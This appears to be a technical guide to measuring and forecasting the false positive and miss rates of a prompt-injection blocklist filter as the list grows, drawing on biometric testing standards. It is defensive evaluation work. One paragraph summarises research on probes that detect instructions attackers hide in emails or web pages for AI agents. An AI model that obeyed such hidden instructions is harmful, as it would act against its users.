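ISO lets testers use the growth formula to estimate the false positive rate only if it agrees with the rates they observe in identification tests. Testers who extrapolate to a database larger than the one they tested must report the model they used. A companion standard, ISO's *Biometric performance estimation methodologies using statistical models* (2024), uses extreme-value statistics to estimate false match rates from small samples, but it doesn't cover searches of a whole list.

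These standards apply only to biometrics, so the developer of a prompt filter would follow them by choice. The 2021 standard also excludes people who deliberately try to defeat the system. That matters little for false positives, but measuring a filter's miss rate requires separate tests with attackers who adapt.

### Measuring growth with a size sweep

In a size sweep, the operator runs the same harmless queries against random subsets of the list of different sizes, keeps the threshold fixed, and plots the false positive rate against list size with logarithmic scales on both axes. If the rate grows in proportion to the list, the points form a straight line, with the rate rising tenfold for every tenfold increase in items. A shallower line usually means that some queries match many items, so even a short list blocks them.

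One search of the full list usually provides all the data. The operator counts how many of the N items each query matches. A query that matches k of them has about this chance of matching something in a random subset of n items:

1 − (1 − n/N)^k

The average over all queries is the expected false positive rate for a list of n items. This shortcut fails if the software adjusts its scores based on the other stored items or searches only part of the list, in which case the operator has to build and search each shorter list.

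Suppose two filters each store 10,000 items, and each wrongly blocks 20 of 100,000 harmless queries. In filter A, every blocked query matches one item. In filter B, ten of the blocked queries match one item each, and the other ten match 50 items each. The sweep gives these rates:

| Stored items | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0002% | 0.0040% |
| 1,000 | 0.0020% | 0.011% |
| 10,000 | 0.020% | 0.020% |

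Filter B's false positives less than double as the list grows from 1,000 to 10,000 items. Extending that trend to a million items gives a predicted false positive rate of about 0.07 percent. That could be far too low, because the ten queries that match only one item may be the first of many accidental matches among ordinary queries.

The number of queries that match exactly one item gives a safer forecast. The filter would stop blocking each of these queries if the operator removed the item it matches, so dividing their number by the length of the list gives the average number of blocked queries that each item adds. If future items resemble the current ones, each will add no more than this on average. Growing the list from 10,000 to a million items adds 99 times its current length, so filter B would block at most about 20 + 99 × 10 = 1,010 of the 100,000 queries, or 1 percent. The limit for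 filter A is 2 percent.

This forecast depends on new items resembling old ones, so the operator should repeat the sweep with items added in the order they actually arrived. The two sweeps can give different rates until they reach the full list, where they must agree. Suppose a random half of the list gives a rate of 0.010 percent, the oldest half gives 0.004 percent and the full list gives 0.020 percent. The newer half then added 0.016 percentage points, four times as much as the older half. If the next 990,000 items matched harmless queries as often as the newer half did, the rate could reach about 3.2 percent, compared with 2 percent if it grew in proportion to the list.

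An operator who can't wait for the real items could pad the list with attacks from public collections. ISO does not consider this good practice, because samples from other sources may behave differently, and it requires testers to report the substitution. Testers can still use a padded list to check whether the software slows down or behaves differently with a million items, but the false positive rate they measure is only a rough guide to the rate with real items.

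### How many harmless queries does the test need?

A test with no false positives doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is r, the chance that n independent queries produce no false positives is (1 − r)^n. This falls to 5 percent when r is about 3/n, so the operator can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than that. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Slides from NIST (2015) list a 1983 medical paper about it with the title *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

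To show that the rate is below 0.01 percent, the operator therefore needs 30,000 harmless queries with no false positives. A filter with a true rate of 0.005 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of passing this test. A larger test can allow some false positives. According to ISO, 30 false positives in n independent trials support a claim that the rate is below 41/n, so a filter with 30 false positives in 410,000 queries would also meet the limit.

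Estimating a rate takes more data than showing that it is below a limit. ISO gives the number of errors a test needs for 90 percent confidence that the true rate is within a given margin of the measured one:

| Margin of error | False positives needed | Queries needed at a 0.02% rate |
|---|---|---|
| ±50% | 11 | 55,000 |
| ±30% | 30 | 150,000 |
| ±10% | 260 | 1.3 million |

These are numbers of queries, and counting query–item pairs instead makes a test look much stronger than it is. Suppose a developer compares 3,000 queries with 10,000 items and finds no matches. That makes 30 million pairs, so the rule of three would put p below one in 10 million. But suppose one harmless query in 2,000 is of an unusual type that matches each item with a probability of one in 1,000. The sample has a 22 percent chance of containing no such query, in which case the test will probably find no matches. Yet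 the true average p is at least one in 2 million, five times the supposed limit. Counting queries gives an upper limit of 0.1 percent for the list-level false positive rate, which is consistent with the 0.05 percent that the unusual queries add.

NIST searched a gallery of 26.1 million mugshots for 331,254 people who were not in it, which amounts to 8.6 trillion comparisons. At a false positive rate of 0.25 percent, about 828 of those searches produced a false match. The precision of the measured rate depends on the number of false matches and the number of people searched. Comparing every query with every item is still worthwhile because it uses the data more efficiently than comparing random pairs, but the 8.6 trillion comparisons are not independent trials.

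Queries from the same person are not independent either. Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, point out that ten attempts by each of 100 people provide less certainty than one attempt by each of 1,000. A standard correction divides the number of queries by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of queries per person and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. If 300 users supply 100 queries each and ρ is 0.05, the 30,000 queries provide about as much information as 5,000 independent ones. If none of them is a false positive, the upper limit on the false positive rate is about 0.06 percent instead of 0.01 percent.

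Biometrics testers often accept this loss because recruiting volunteers is expensive. In an example from *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, the same effort can collect 1,200 attempts from 200 people or 240 attempts from 240 people, and the first option may still give the better estimate. A filter operator with a large log can instead take one query from each of 30,000 users.

If some users have to contribute several queries, the operator can estimate the margin of error by bootstrapping. The software randomly draws users from the test, allowing repeats, until it has a sample of the original size, then recalculates the false positive rate. ISO recommends repeating this at least 1,000 times for a 95 percent range. ISO's procedure for single comparisons also redraws the stored records, but an operator measuring a list-level rate should keep the list fixed. A redrawn list would contain only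 about 63 percent of the distinct items, so it would match too few queries.

### Random negatives and hard ones

The choice of harmless queries can change the result more than the size of the test. Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, tested software that decides from two companies' names whether they have the same owner. The benchmark contains three kinds of wrong pairs. Random pairs join a company to an unrelated parent company. "Same block" pairs are ones that a real system's first filtering step would select for comparison, and "hard string" pairs share a distinctive word. These are the false positive rates of three methods:

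| Method | Random pairs | Same block | Hard string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared distinctive words | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| Shared three-letter sequences, weighted by rarity | 0.0% | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| MiniLM embeddings | 0.0% | 2.6% | 6.5% |

All three methods look perfect on random pairs, but they make mistakes on hard pairs. Embeddings, the strongest method overall, make the most mistakes on names with a shared word.

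Even the 0.0 percent result doesn't rule out frequent false matches on a long list. The test set had about 8,200 wrong pairs, or roughly 2,700 of each kind if they were equally common. By the rule of three, a method with no errors on 2,700 pairs could still have a false match rate as high as 0.11 percent per pair. At that rate, two-thirds of unrelated names would falsely match at least one company on a list of 1,000.

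*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports an even larger gap in a different kind of safety filter. The paper studies probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to detect prompt injections. These are instructions that an attacker hides in an email or web page for an AI agent to read. In the usual test, the probes scored 0.97 to 1.00 on a scale where 1 means every attack ranks above every harmless case. A simple model given only text lengths and the position in the conversation scored almost as well.

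The researchers then tested the probes on harmless cases that closely matched the attacks. At the default threshold, in applications the probes had seen during training, they flagged a median of 80 percent of conversations that differed from the attack conversations only in lacking the attack. They also flagged 98 percent of harmless notices in the same format as an attack. Adding such cases to the training data cut these rates to 17 and 11 percent. Probes don't store a list, so the study didn't test the effect of list size, but it shows that an easy set of harmless examples can badly mislead a developer.

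An operator should report results for live traffic and hard negatives separately, because a combined rate depends mostly on the share of hard negatives in the test set. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.02 percent of live harmless queries and 5 percent of hard negatives. A test set with 1 percent hard negatives gives a rate of 0.07 percent, and one with 50 percent gives 2.5 percent. The live rate predicts how many people the filter will wrongly block. The hard-negative rate shows which harmless uses are most at risk, and a few thousand queries can be enough to measure how new items change it. Once the filter blocks almost every hard negative, that rate can barely rise, and only live traffic will show the effect of adding more items.

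Live samples also contain real attacks. If one query in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 100,000 contains about ten attacks, and a filter that catches 90 percent of attacks will flag nine of them. If it also flags 20 harmless queries, counting all 29 as false positives would overstate the rate by 45 percent. Someone should therefore review every flagged query, using rules set in advance. ISO asks testers to document any results they remove and to declare whether they count matches between known twins and other close relatives, who are the hard negatives of face recognition.

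### Converting the rate into precision

Precision, the share of blocked queries that are really harmful, also depends on prevalence, which is how common harmful queries are. If π is the prevalence, r is the recall (1 minus the miss rate) and f is the false positive rate, then:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

This table uses a recall of 90 percent and two false positive rates, 0.02 and 0.11 percent. They are the rates that the ImageNet test found for PDQ with 100,000 and 500,000 items:

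| Harmful queries | Precision at 0.02% | Precision at 0.11% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 98% | 89% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 31% | 8% |
| 1 in a million | 0.4% | 0.08% |

If one query in 10,000 is harmful, as might be true on a real platform, growing the list fivefold cuts precision from 31 to 8 percent. Reviewers would then see about 12 harmless queries for every harmful one, up from about two. On a test set that is half harmful, the longer list doesn't appear to make the filter worse.

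Gupta shows how prevalence can distort other scores too. A method that declares every pair a match is useless, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 98.6 on one group of pairs and 18.5 on another. The scores differ because 97.3 percent of the pairs in the first group are true matches, compared with 10.2 percent in the second.

The most useful figure for planning is often a count, because an operator can compare it directly with the number of cases reviewers can handle. Kale and Vishwanath report how many outputs per million a probe sends to a slower second check, assuming that 1 percent are attacks. At that attack rate, a threshold that flags 1 percent of normal outputs produces 9,900 false alarms per million outputs, about as many as there are attacks.

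### A plan for growth from 10,000 to a million items

Suppose an operator launches a prompt filter with 10,000 stored attacks, expects the list to reach a million, and will accept a false positive rate of up to 0.02 percent on live traffic. If false positives grow in proportion to the list, setting the threshold for 0.01 percent leaves room for the list to double. The operator then has to recalibrate at each doubling, which means six times on the way to a million.

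Before launch, the operator collects four sets of queries:

- 150,000 harmless live queries from different users, for setting the threshold
- another 150,000 from other users, for testing it
- 2,000 hard negatives, such as questions from security researchers and lessons about phishing
- 3,000 reworded versions of stored attacks, for measuring misses

The first two sets must be separate because the operator chooses the threshold that gives the target rate on the first. At a miss rate of about 8 percent, the last set produces about 250 misses, enough to estimate that rate to within roughly a tenth of its value. The operator then runs both size sweeps, one with random subsets of the blocklist and one with entries added in order of arrival, and saves every query's highest similarity.

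At each update, the operator does the following before the new items go live:

1. Compare all the saved harmless queries with the new items only.
2. Count the test queries and hard negatives that the filter would newly block, and have someone check them.
3. Look for new items that match two or more test queries. At launch, an average item matches only one harmless query in 100 million, so two matches in 150,000 are a strong sign of a hub.
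4. Add reworded versions of some new attacks to the miss test and run it again.

Testing the same queries before and after an update makes small changes easier to see. If 20 queries in one sample match the old list and 28 in a different sample match the new one, the difference could easily be due to chance. If both lists are tested on the same sample, and the original 20 queries still match along with eight others, the new items caused all eight additional matches.

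The operator recalibrates if any of these things happens:

- The test set shows 22 or more false positives. If the true rate has reached 0.02 percent, this will happen about 95 percent of the time. If it is still 0.01 percent, it will happen about 5 percent of the time, or somewhat more often because the calibration is also imprecise.
- A batch blocks far more harmless queries than its size would suggest. If 15 test queries match a list of 20,000 items, another 5,000 similar items should add at most about four. If they add 12, the operator should hold back the batch and find out which items are responsible.
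- The encoder, the search software or the traffic changes. A new encoder or new search software also calls for a new size sweep.

To detect changes in traffic, the operator regularly collects new harmless queries and runs them against both the current list and an older copy. If the new queries match the older copy more often than earlier queries did, the traffic has changed. If they match the older copy at the same rate as before but match the current list more often, the added items caused the increase.

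The operator also has to compare miss rates at the same list-level false positive rate. ISO describes this comparison for growing databases, with the threshold adjusted to each size. This table applies it to the earlier example with normal scores, with one harmful query in 10,000:

| Stored items | False positives, launch threshold | Misses | Precision | False positives, recalibrated | Misses | Precision |
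|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 8% | 48% | 0.01% | 8% | 48% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 8% | 8% | 0.01% | 16% | 46% |
| 1 million | 1.0% | 8% | 0.9% | 0.01% | 26% | 42% |

The recalibrated columns show that the filter misses about three times as many reworded attacks with a million items as with 10,000. An operator who kept the launch threshold and looked only at misses would see no effect from growth. If a 26 percent miss rate is too high, recalibration can't help, and the operator needs a better encoder or a second check.

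To choose between two encoders, the operator should set each one's threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.01 percent on the full list, then compare their misses. The encoder that does better with 10,000 items may do worse with a million, so the comparison is worth repeating as the list grows.
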